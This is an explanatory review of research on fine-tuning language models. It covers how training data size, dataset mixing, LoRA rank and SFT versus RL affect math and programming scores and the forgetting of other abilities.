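P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/b). For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, b is 7.66, so each doubling raises the score by about 9% of its current value. For the same model on HumanEval+, b is 23.43, so each doubling raises the score by only 3%. The table shows scores calculated from the fitted curves, not individual measurements.

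| Base model | GSM8K after 100 → 1,000 → 7,500 examples | HumanEval+ after 100 → 1,000 → 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 10 → 15 → 22 | 8 → 10 → 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 → 33 → 49 | 22 → 25 → 29 |
| Llama-3 8B | 36 → 48 → 62 | 33 → 36 → 40 |

Llama-3 8B scored higher on both tests after 100 examples than Llama-2 7B did after thousands. Base models that were ahead with little data stayed ahead as the data increased, and on GSM8K the newer models also gained more points from the same data. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of new questions in the style of GSM8K, which makes it unlikely that leaked test questions explain the Llama-3 curve. The formula describes only the range they tested, since extending the GSM8K curve for Llama-3 8B would put its score above 100% after about 280,000 examples.

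### Wrong format and wrong reasoning

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and later training mainly selects a style and format. If so, a few examples should bring a model close to its best score. The GSM8K curves do not fit this prediction well, but scores could still be rising because the answers follow the required format more and more reliably.

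Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 8B gave on GSM8K before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and 7,500 examples. GPT-4o then checked each answer for formatting, arithmetic and reasoning errors, and an answer could have more than one type. The required format was sub-questions with their answers, then a marker, then the final number. The first 100 examples brought nearly all the improvement in format, whereas arithmetic and reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

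Format therefore explains only the early part of the gain. The later part may come from a new skill or from more reliable use of an old one, since either could make a model reason correctly more often on a single attempt. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities but conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

They also compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each. One was LIMA, a collection of carefully chosen general prompts and answers that its creators had used to argue for the hypothesis. The other came from GSM8K's training problems. Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA and 46.5% after training on the math problems. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the test questions, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the math model's 0.24% of the time. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 had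 also preferred the model that was weaker at math.

### Mixing datasets, and training on one after another

Because developers usually want one model that can do several things, Dong and colleagues compared ways of combining their three datasets. The top row of the table gives the scores of three models, each trained only on the dataset that matches its test.

| Training | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: HumanEval | 7B: MT-Bench | 33B: GSM8K | 33B: HumanEval | 33B: MT-Bench |
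|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching dataset only | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then math, then chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and math mixed, then chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| The same, with 1/256 of the code and math data added to the chat data | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

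Mixing all the training data together lowered math scores slightly and programming scores more. The largest model solved about 13 fewer programming exercises than the 44 it could otherwise solve. Math scores fell most when models were trained on chat data last. The smallest model's GSM8K score was then 17 or 18 points below that of the model trained on math alone.

Adding 430 math solutions and 78 programming exercises to the final stage restored 9 of those points in the smallest model and 12 of the 14 points the largest had lost. A few hundred solutions are far too few to teach the skill from scratch. The fitted curve for Llama-2 7B predicts a GSM8K score of only about 13% from 430 examples alone. The added examples more likely kept the model using a skill it already had, which suggests that some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to elicit that skill.

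Models trained on 1/256 of all three datasets mostly did better than models trained on 1/256 of one, although the smallest model did worse at programming. Where mixing the datasets did help that model, it began to hurt somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. To check whether the gains came from math and programming questions among the ShareGPT exchanges, Dong and colleagues removed those, which left 63,000 of the 86,000 exchanges. Mixing still helped with small amounts of data and hurt less with large amounts. The researchers think varied data help when examples are scarce, while code and math in an unfamiliar style act as noise when examples are plentiful.

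### Question-answer pairs against raw text

Biderman and colleagues compared two kinds of training data on one base model, Llama-2 7B. They fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs, either Magicoder-Evol-Instruct for programming or MetaMathQA for math, for up to 16 passes. In separate runs, they trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text from the same fields. To measure forgetting, they averaged its scores on three multiple-choice tests, two of common sense and one of school science. The table shows each run's results at the point where it did best on its target test.

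| Training data | Tokens processed | Target test | Target score (%) | Common sense and science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | 0.58 billion | HumanEval | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Raw Python code | 20 billion | HumanEval | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Math questions and answers | 0.41 billion | GSM8K | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| Raw mathematical web text | 20 billion | GSM8K | 29.3 | 61.8 |

Training on question-answer pairs raised Llama-2 7B's GSM8K score more than training on mathematical web text did, and it took far fewer tokens. The model started at 14.5%. The first 2 billion tokens of web text barely changed the score, and 4 billion brought it to 22.4%. One pass through the 103 million tokens of MetaMathQA, a question-answer set, brought it to 60.4%.

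The main reason is that the question-answer sets look like the tests. MetaMathQA reworks the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. About 155,000 of its 395,000 items are new solutions to the original questions, filtered for correct final answers. Another 130,000 are rewordings. For example, the reworded version of a GSM8K question about buying vegetables for ratatouille keeps the same vegetables, weights and prices. The remaining 110,000 replace one of a problem's numbers with X and give the answer, so that the model must solve for X. MetaMathQA does not include GSM8K's test questions, but its questions are of the same type.

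The raw text is much less like an exam. A sample page from the mathematical collection is a forum thread in which someone cannot find the mistake in their calculation of a poker hand's odds. A sample Python file contains functions for sending requests to a code-hosting website. Such text may still teach a model something useful that does not immediately show up in test scores. The comparison measures which data raise a score fastest, not which would better prepare a model for further fine-tuning.

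Results from different teams suggest that training on varied solutions and wordings of the same questions also helps. With 7,500 solutions to GSM8K's training questions, the fitted curve for Llama-2 7B gives an accuracy of about 22%. The older LLaMA 7B reached 49.1% with the 110,000 solutions that Dong and colleagues used for the same questions. Llama-2 7B reached 64.2% with MetaMathQA, which adds rewordings and the questions from MATH. The teams trained and tested their models differently, so the exact gaps mean little, but those differences alone probably cannot explain a range this wide.

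A large dataset without this focus helped much less. Biderman and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Tülu-v2-mix, whose 326,000 examples include conversations, chains of thought, science and code. After two passes through the data, the model scored 32.4% on GSM8K, about half the score from fine-tuning on a similar number of MetaMathQA examples.

In programming, the difficulty of the training exercises may matter as well as their resemblance to the test. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct consists of harder versions of Code Alpaca's exercises. LLaMA 7B scored 18.4% on HumanEval after training on Code Alpaca, and Llama-2 7B scored 49.7% after training on the harder set. The base models explain little of this difference, since Wang and colleagues found them only about 2 points apart before fine-tuning. But Magicoder-Evol-Instruct is also more than five times as large as Code Alpaca, so its size may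 account for part of the gain.

These programming gains reflected more than greater consistency. When Biderman and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts per exercise, the fine-tuned models still solved substantially more of HumanEval than the base model did, although the gap narrowed beyond about 16 attempts. Training on 73 million tokens of programming questions apparently enabled the models to solve some exercises that the base model rarely or never solved. By contrast, Cobbe and colleagues had found that the share of GSM8K problems solved within 100 attempts fell after the first few passes through the training data.

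### Forgetting, and how LoRA limits it

Fine-tuning on programming did the most harm to other abilities. The lightly trained versions of Llama-2 7B scored around 65% on the common-sense and science tests, where guessing would give about 33%. Training on programming questions lowered the score to 59.5% after one pass, 44.6% after eight and 41.4% after sixteen. Math questions did less harm, with a score of 55.9% after sixteen passes. Raw mathematical text did the least, perhaps because it consists largely of ordinary English sentences. Extra passes could also hurt the model on the target task, as its GSM8K score fell from 64.2% after four passes through MetaMathQA to 59.9% after sixteen.

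LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits how much fine-tuning can change a model. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA keeps a pretrained matrix W fixed and adds a correction, so the model uses W + γAB, where A and B are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then A is 4,096 × r and B is r × 4,096. The rank, r, is the maximum number of independent directions in which the correction can change W. With r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many as the 16.8 million in W. With r = 256, it adjusts 12.5% as many.

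The table shows how rank affected learning and forgetting in Biderman and colleagues' experiments after four passes through the question-answer sets. "Other" is the average of the common-sense and science tests.

| Method | Programming data: HumanEval | Programming data: other | Math data: GSM8K | Math data: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 58.0 | 61.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
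| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0 | 51.2 | 64.2 | 59.0 |

A higher LoRA rank generally meant more learning and more forgetting. LoRA with rank 256 matched the best score of full fine-tuning on programming data while forgetting far less, but it had little advantage on math data.

LoRA was much less effective on raw text. After training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, the rank-16 LoRA model scored 15.8% on GSM8K, barely above its starting score, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 29.3%. The weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those typically used with LoRA. One possible explanation is that a model needs only a small change to bring out a skill it nearly has, but a large one to absorb billions of tokens of new material. The evidence is indirect, because there might be a low-rank solution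 that ordinary training does not find, and the researchers did not measure the ranks for question-answer data.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, asked whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both did equally well on the new task. But it forgot more with some settings for the learning rate and scaling factor, and it tended to forget more when they trained a model on many tasks one after another.

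### What the base model has already learned

How much a dataset improves a model depends on the model's earlier training. Codex started from GPT models that could hardly program, and it reached 28.8% on HumanEval after training on 100 billion tokens of code. Chen and colleagues collected the code from Python files in 54 million public GitHub repositories and removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes.

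GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, scored 11.4% on HumanEval without any such second stage, because 8% of its pretraining text was code from GitHub. A model can apparently learn basic programming at either stage if it is trained on enough code.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Codex further on correct standalone functions, the kind of code HumanEval tests. The score rose from 28.8% to 37.7% with a single attempt per problem and from 70.2% to 77.5% with 100 attempts. These gains are useful but much smaller than those from the earlier training on 100 billion tokens.

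A comparison of two Google models shows the opposite case, in which fine-tuning adds little because of a model's earlier training. PaLM 8B is a general base model with 8 billion weights. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained it on another 164 billion tokens, 95% of them from mathematical web pages and research papers, to produce Minerva 8B. They then fine-tuned both models on the training problems of MATH, the collection of competition problems, in three ways that differed only in the examples placed before each problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

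| Training and prompt | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, four examples | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuning with four fixed examples | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuning with four random examples | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Fine-tuning with no examples | 5.6 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning nearly quadrupled PaLM's score, but the score was still less than half of Minerva's. Minerva gained nothing from fine-tuning, even though Lewkowycz and colleagues picked the snapshot of each fine-tuned model that did best on the test, which biases the results in favor of fine-tuning. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning becomes less useful as the earlier training text gets better and more varied.

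That conclusion does not hold for every kind of fine-tuning data. On GSM8K, Llama-3 8B had better pretraining than Llama-2 7B and still gained more from the same examples. Fine-tuning on different data later raised scores on MATH as well. Hou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 63.6% on MATH500 before fine-tuning, and a related Qwen model of the same size reached 92.8% after training on DeepSeek's long solutions. Minerva's result shows that a few thousand short, human-written solutions added nothing to a model that had already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

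The earlier gains on GSM8K are hard to repeat with newer base models. Qwen2.5-7B scores 88.6% before fine-tuning, well above the 64.2% that Llama-2 7B reached after fine-tuning on MetaMathQA. The steady rise that Dong and colleagues saw therefore applies to models that still had a lot to learn about grade-school problems.

One experiment with a newer model and much harder questions found no statistically significant improvement from fine-tuning. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) turned theorems from recent research papers into 633 questions with a single exact answer, such as a formula for the number of triangles in a certain graph. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 500 of the questions and tested it on the other 133, repeating the test five times. The loss fell quickly on the training questions but fluctuated and rose on the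 test questions, a sign that the model was memorizing answers instead of learning a method that worked on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model lacked specialized knowledge or skills that simple fine-tuning could not supply. But their test could easily have missed a small gain. The original model solved 12.5% of the full set. At that rate it would solve about 17 of 133 questions, and a gain of five percentage points would add only about seven correct answers. The dataset also gives only a final answer for each question, with no derivation, and Cobbe and colleagues had found that training on final answers alone works poorly even for grade-school problems. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before answering, solved 49.1% of the full set without any fine-tuning on these questions.

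## Comparisons of math-trained models on code and other tasks

Solving a math problem and writing a program both take a series of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result, so training on one might help with the other. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave math-trained models 12 tests, four of them on math. They concluded that RL on math usually preserves or improves a model's other abilities, while SFT often damages them. Their programming results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

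### Released models

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 open models, most of which other teams had released, and compared each fine-tuned model with the one it started from. The table shows some of the results. IFEval consists of about 500 requests with instructions that a program can check.

| Fine-tuned model | Method | Starting model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
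| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | base | 62.1 → 87.0 | 14.7 → 55.3 | 32.2 → 46.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | instruction-tuned | 72.8 → 90.0 | 32.9 → 65.2 | 80.0 → 41.4 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT | instruction-tuned | 72.8 → 75.8 | 32.9 → 10.7 | 80.0 → 40.2 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | instruction-tuned | 80.0 → 86.4 | 49.0 → 58.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | base | 59.1 → 69.8 | 7.8 → 14.7 | 47.4 → 48.4 |
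| SimpleRL-14B | RL | base | 64.2 → 75.0 | 15.3 → 37.9 | 57.2 → 63.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | base | 42.8 → 88.4 | 28.6 → 52.6 | 83.8 → 59.8 |

On the four tests that call for little reasoning, including IFEval, all nine SFT models did worse overall than their starting models, while five of the six RL models did better. On LiveCodeBench, seven of the nine SFT models and all six RL models improved. Some of those gains are not transfer from math, since DeepSeek's training data, for example, included more than 200,000 programming examples.

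The models differ in too many ways for the audit to show that the training method caused the difference. All six RL models started from base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Those versions started with higher scores, so their scores could drop more. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scores 47.4% on IFEval as a base model and 80.0% in its instruction-tuned version.

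Most of the RL models also improved less at math. SimpleRL-7B rose from 3.3% to 15.7% on AIME 2024, while OpenThinker3-7B rose from 12.0% to 67.8%. A model that changes little in training has less opportunity to forget other skills. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RL model with the largest math gain, lost 24 points on IFEval, while LIMO-32B, an SFT model, lost only 3.

Two models allow a closer comparison of SFT and RL because both were trained on the same questions, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba base model with 14 billion weights. Another team built the RL model, General-Reasoner, using 232,000 questions on math, chemistry, business and other subjects. Huan and colleagues trained the SFT model on a stronger model's solutions to those questions. The SFT model did better than the RL model on AIME 2024 (35.0% against 24.4%) but worse on MATH500 (78.4% against 83.0%). On LiveCodeBench, the base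 model scored 29.7%, the SFT model 19.7% and the RL model 32.9%.

### The same math questions with SFT and with RL

For their main experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 math problems. For SFT, they used solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with the correct final answer. They made one set with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, which produces long chains of thought, and another with it off. For RL, Qwen3-14B-Base generated 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for correct answers.

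| Test | What it covers | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | math | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | math | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | math | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | math | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
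| ACPBench | planning, multiple choice | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | exams for health specialists | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

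SFT on thinking-mode solutions raised the MATH500 score by 25 points, and RL raised it by 27. But the LiveCodeBench score fell by 8 points under SFT and rose by 11 under RL. SFT's gains did carry over to science questions.

The steep drops at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence of lost ability. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's own general-purpose version of Qwen3-14B, which lets users switch a thinking mode on and off. It scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval with thinking off. With thinking on, the same weights scored 42.9% and 5.5%, almost as low as the SFT model's scores. The general-purpose model had clearly not lost the ability, and scores far below chance often indicate a problem with the answer format.

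Thinking cannot fully explain the drop in programming, since the general-purpose model scored 81.0% on LiveCodeBench with thinking on and 51.8% with it off, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on math with RL. Alibaba's broader training started from the same base model and led to much higher programming scores than math training did by either method.

RL's gain in programming might be elicitation, meaning that practice on math problems taught the base model to use programming skills it already had. Huan and colleagues did not report how many programming problems the base model could solve when given many attempts, which would have helped test this explanation.

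The two methods used the same questions but different amounts of computation. RL made 140 updates with 512 problems each, about one and a half passes through the data. The model wrote 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.1 million in total. SFT also made one and a half passes, but it trained on ready-made solutions. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 50 times that of RL. The rates are not directly comparable because the two methods compute their updates differently, but SFT might have done less damage with a lower learning rate.

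### How the Transferability Index can mislead

To summarize their results, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the base model's score. They then average these relative gains within each group of tests and divide the average for one group by the average for math:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on math tests)

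An index of 100 means the other scores rose by the same percentage as the math scores, and a negative index means the other scores fell overall. The table shows the index for the four reasoning tests outside math.

| Relative gain over the base model | SFT, thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +300% | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | +298% | +309% |
| MATH500 | +41% | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | −10% | +21% |
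| **Math average** | **+157%** | **+176%** |
| LiveCodeBench | −26% | +37% |
| GPQA Diamond | +31% | +35% |
| ACPBench | +541% | +511% |
| HeadQA | −7% | +7% |
| **Average of these four** | **+135%** | **+148%** |
| **Index** | **86** | **84** |
| **Index without ACPBench** | **−0.5** | **15** |

The published figures of 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL do not follow from the published scores. The formula reproduces the other four indices in the same table, so these two figures are probably errors. Correcting them puts SFT slightly ahead of RL on a measure that Huan and colleagues used to argue for RL.

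Nearly all of the SFT model's index comes from ACPBench, a multiple-choice test. The base model scored only 10.7% on it, so the SFT model's rise to 68.6% counts as a 541% gain, which outweighs the other three tests combined. Without ACPBench, the SFT model shows no overall transfer to other reasoning tasks, and the RL model shows a little. The pattern is the same in percentage points, with average changes on the remaining three tests of +0.9 for SFT and +9.5 for RL.

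Relative gains exaggerate small improvements from a low starting score. The smallest model in the audit, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.4% to 0.6% on LiveCodeBench after RL. This is a 50% relative gain, larger than the 37% gain of the 14-billion-parameter model, which went from 29.7% to 40.6%. The relative gain is undefined when the starting score is zero, as the smallest model's was on both AIME tests. That model's published index of 93.7 matches the formula's result when AIME is left out.

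Dividing by the math gain also means that a model that barely improves at math can get a very large index. SFT on solutions written without thinking raised math scores by an average of only 18%, but the resulting model's index is 741.5. That is almost nine times the RL model's corrected index, even though the RL model scored higher on three of the four tests. The individual scores are therefore a better guide to transfer than the index.

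### Drift away from the base model

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and RL to drift, which is how far training moves a model from its starting point. SFT trains the model to reproduce another model's text, including phrases and habits it would rarely produce itself. RL mostly shifts probability among answers the model was already fairly likely to write.

In one example, a user asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first, with no words before it. The RL model repeated the request and wrote a suitable email but left out the brackets. The SFT model began with "Okay, so I need to write an email" and then produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive deliberation about the instructions. It picked up this habit from the long solutions it was trained on, and the habit kept it from following a simple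 request.

Huan and colleagues measured drift in the models' output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to output y, and p(y) is the probability after fine-tuning, one form of the divergence is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the base model gives each of two words a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

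On MATH500, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the model that learned from solutions without thinking. On IFEval, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. The RL model stayed closer to the base model even though the team had switched off the usual penalty for diverging from it.

The team also checked where each token in a fine-tuned model's answer ranked among the base model's possible next tokens. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the same SFT model. In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens of the RL model's solution had shifted in rank, compared with 390 for an SFT model. Part of that gap exists because the SFT model's solution was longer. Both models found the right answer, but the SFT model then questioned and rederived it several times.

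In a third measurement, Huan and colleagues examined how training changed a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They reduced each list to its position along two main directions of variation and measured how far the average position moved.

| Average shift in hidden states | Math | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
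| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

RL moved the hidden states least in every group, but the size of the shift does not match the change in scores well. On the non-reasoning tests, RL and SFT with thinking produced nearly equal shifts, yet RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered them. In the audit, OpenThinker2-7B's hidden states moved about 27 times as far as S1.1-7B's on non-reasoning tests, but its average score drop was only slightly larger, at 31 points compared with 25.

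These measurements show that SFT and RL changed the model by different amounts, but they don't establish that drift caused the drop in scores. SFT might produce large drift and low scores for separate reasons. Less drift also cannot fully explain RL's gains in programming, since a model that did not drift would score the same as the base model.

### Predicting forgetting from drift

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) tested the link between drift and forgetting more directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model on math, chemistry questions or software tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including HumanEval. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, so their results depend less on a single choice of learning rate than those of Huan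 and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning (RL) improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the older ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar performance only by reducing performance on the older tasks, and the trade-off was worst for math, where even small gains came with sharp losses. Larger models had the same problem. After SFT on the chemistry questions, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all reached high accuracy only by losing earlier abilities.

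To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and Agrawal's team ran a much smaller experiment with a simple image-recognition network. The network first learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and checked how well it still recognized clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. One version of SFT trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any label that was correct under the even-odd rule.

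The more the network's output on the digit task diverged from its original output, the more it forgot about clothing. Results for SFT and RL fell on the same curve, and KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Changes in the network's weights and hidden states accounted for less of it, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58 for weights and 0.52 and 0.55 for hidden states. The weaker fit for hidden states is another reason to be cautious about the hidden-state evidence from Huan and colleagues. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisy measurements.

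The digit task was also simple enough to calculate which correct labels would move the network least from its original output. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. So in this experiment, the choice of training answers caused the forgetting, not SFT itself. Consistent with this, later studies have found conditions in which SFT on math does improve programming.

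RL's advantage over SFT came from training on the model's own output, not from making wrong attempts less probable. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of RL that used only the model's correct attempts, and the model retained its earlier abilities about as well as with ordinary RL. A model trained on both right and wrong answers written by other models forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

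For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers the remaining 0.4. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers yields the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original model, with a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If a teacher's solutions always use the second answer, SFT pulls the model toward giving only that answer, which is also always correct but much further from the original model, with a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

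Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct solution under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also uses divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ p₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit experiment. They do not know why a large change on a new task should disrupt old ones. Their evidence that drift predicts forgetting is good for small and medium-sized models, but the most direct evidence that reducing drift reduces forgetting comes from a network far simpler than a language model.

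### Uneven changes in particular skills

A single score can hide the loss of one skill behind a gain in another. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, therefore wrote separate problems for five skills:

- calculation, such as finding a number's second-largest prime factor
- enumeration, or listing every case that meets certain conditions
- simulation, or following a process step by step
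- fact retrieval, such as recalling and applying a theorem
- diagnosis, or finding a mistake that the researchers planted in a solution

One study tested the 14-billion-weight SFT and RL models from Huan and colleagues and trained smaller models with the same recipe. On math problems, the large SFT model scored below its base model on calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval. A 4-billion-weight SFT model scored about three times as high as its base model on diagnosis but lower on enumeration and simulation. RL changed the five skills more evenly.

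The gain in diagnosis is plausible, since the long solutions used for SFT contain a lot of checking. A model can apparently learn to check solutions while getting worse at other steps needed to produce them, which would help explain why better math scores don't necessarily lead to better programs. However, this analysis does not independently confirm the original finding, because it uses the same 14-billion-weight models and Maggie Huan is an author of both papers.

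Bai and colleagues also report that SFT and RL changed the weights by almost the same total amount, and conclude that the training objective matters more than the size of the change. Their measurement is hard to interpret because they count about 1.4 billion changed weights and report this as 98% of the total, but the model has 14 billion weights. The digit experiment is stronger evidence for their conclusion, because weight changes there predicted forgetting poorly.

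### Training on programming problems and testing on math

Training on programming data can also make a model worse at math. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion weights, on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, with specific input values added. They used the model with thinking off. They also had a language model rewrite the problems as everyday stories that require the same calculations but do not mention programming.

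| Training of Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average of four math tests | HumanEval | Average of three code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 78.3 | 15.6 | 64.2 | 31.7 | 46.9 |
| SFT, original contest problems | 71.5 | 40.4 | 6.7 | 43.4 | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| SFT, problems rewritten as stories | 91.0 | 77.6 | 16.7 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 46.2 |
| RL, original contest problems | 89.4 | 75.5 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 25.6 | 42.1 |

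After SFT on the original problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's math score fell by 20.8 points. That left it 21.6 points behind the story-trained model, which is the figure Zhang and colleagues emphasize. An 8-billion-parameter model lost a similar amount, falling from 66.7% to 45.0%. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only about four more of HumanEval's 164 exercises than before, and its average on the code tests fell.

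RL on the same problems left the math average almost unchanged, as the drift explanation predicts. But it lowered the code average by nearly 5 points, so training on a model's own attempts does not guarantee improvement even in a closely related field. The HumanEval scores may be unreliable. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7%, well below the 49.7% the much older Llama-2 7B reached after fine-tuning, which suggests that the testing procedure rejected some correct programs.

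Zhang and colleagues think contest problems prompt a model to recall familiar program templates instead of reasoning about the question. When they gave an untrained Qwen3 model contest problems that asked for the result on a specific input, it tried to write code 38.7% of the time. It answered 18.4% of the questions correctly when it tried to write code and 27.2% when it didn't. With the story versions of the problems, it tried to write code only 0.7% of the time, and its overall accuracy rose from 23.8% to 42.2%.

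This supports their account of how a problem's wording affects a model, but it does not establish why SFT on the original problems did so much damage. Their paper lists the same scores elsewhere under a different training method, so it is unclear exactly what kind of solutions the model learned from. The story-trained model's math scores may also come from something other than the stories. By default, Zhang and colleagues mixed ordinary math problems into their SFT data to limit forgetting, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that even a small share of such data can make a large difference.

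## Experiments on when math training does carry over to code

Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on math lowered a model's programming score, but they made only one and a half passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, started with the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, then varied the length of training, the training data and the model itself. Training only on math, with long, checked solutions and eight passes through the data, raised the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

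### Longer training on the same problems

The main training set has 20,480 math problems. Qwen3-32B wrote several solutions to each problem with its thinking mode on, and the researchers kept one that reached the correct answer. Solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Training took 640 updates of 256 examples each, or eight passes through the set, and the researchers also tested the model during training. The table averages three runs that differed only in their random seed.

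| Updates | Passes | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 | ¼ | 24.3 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | ½ | 39.1 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
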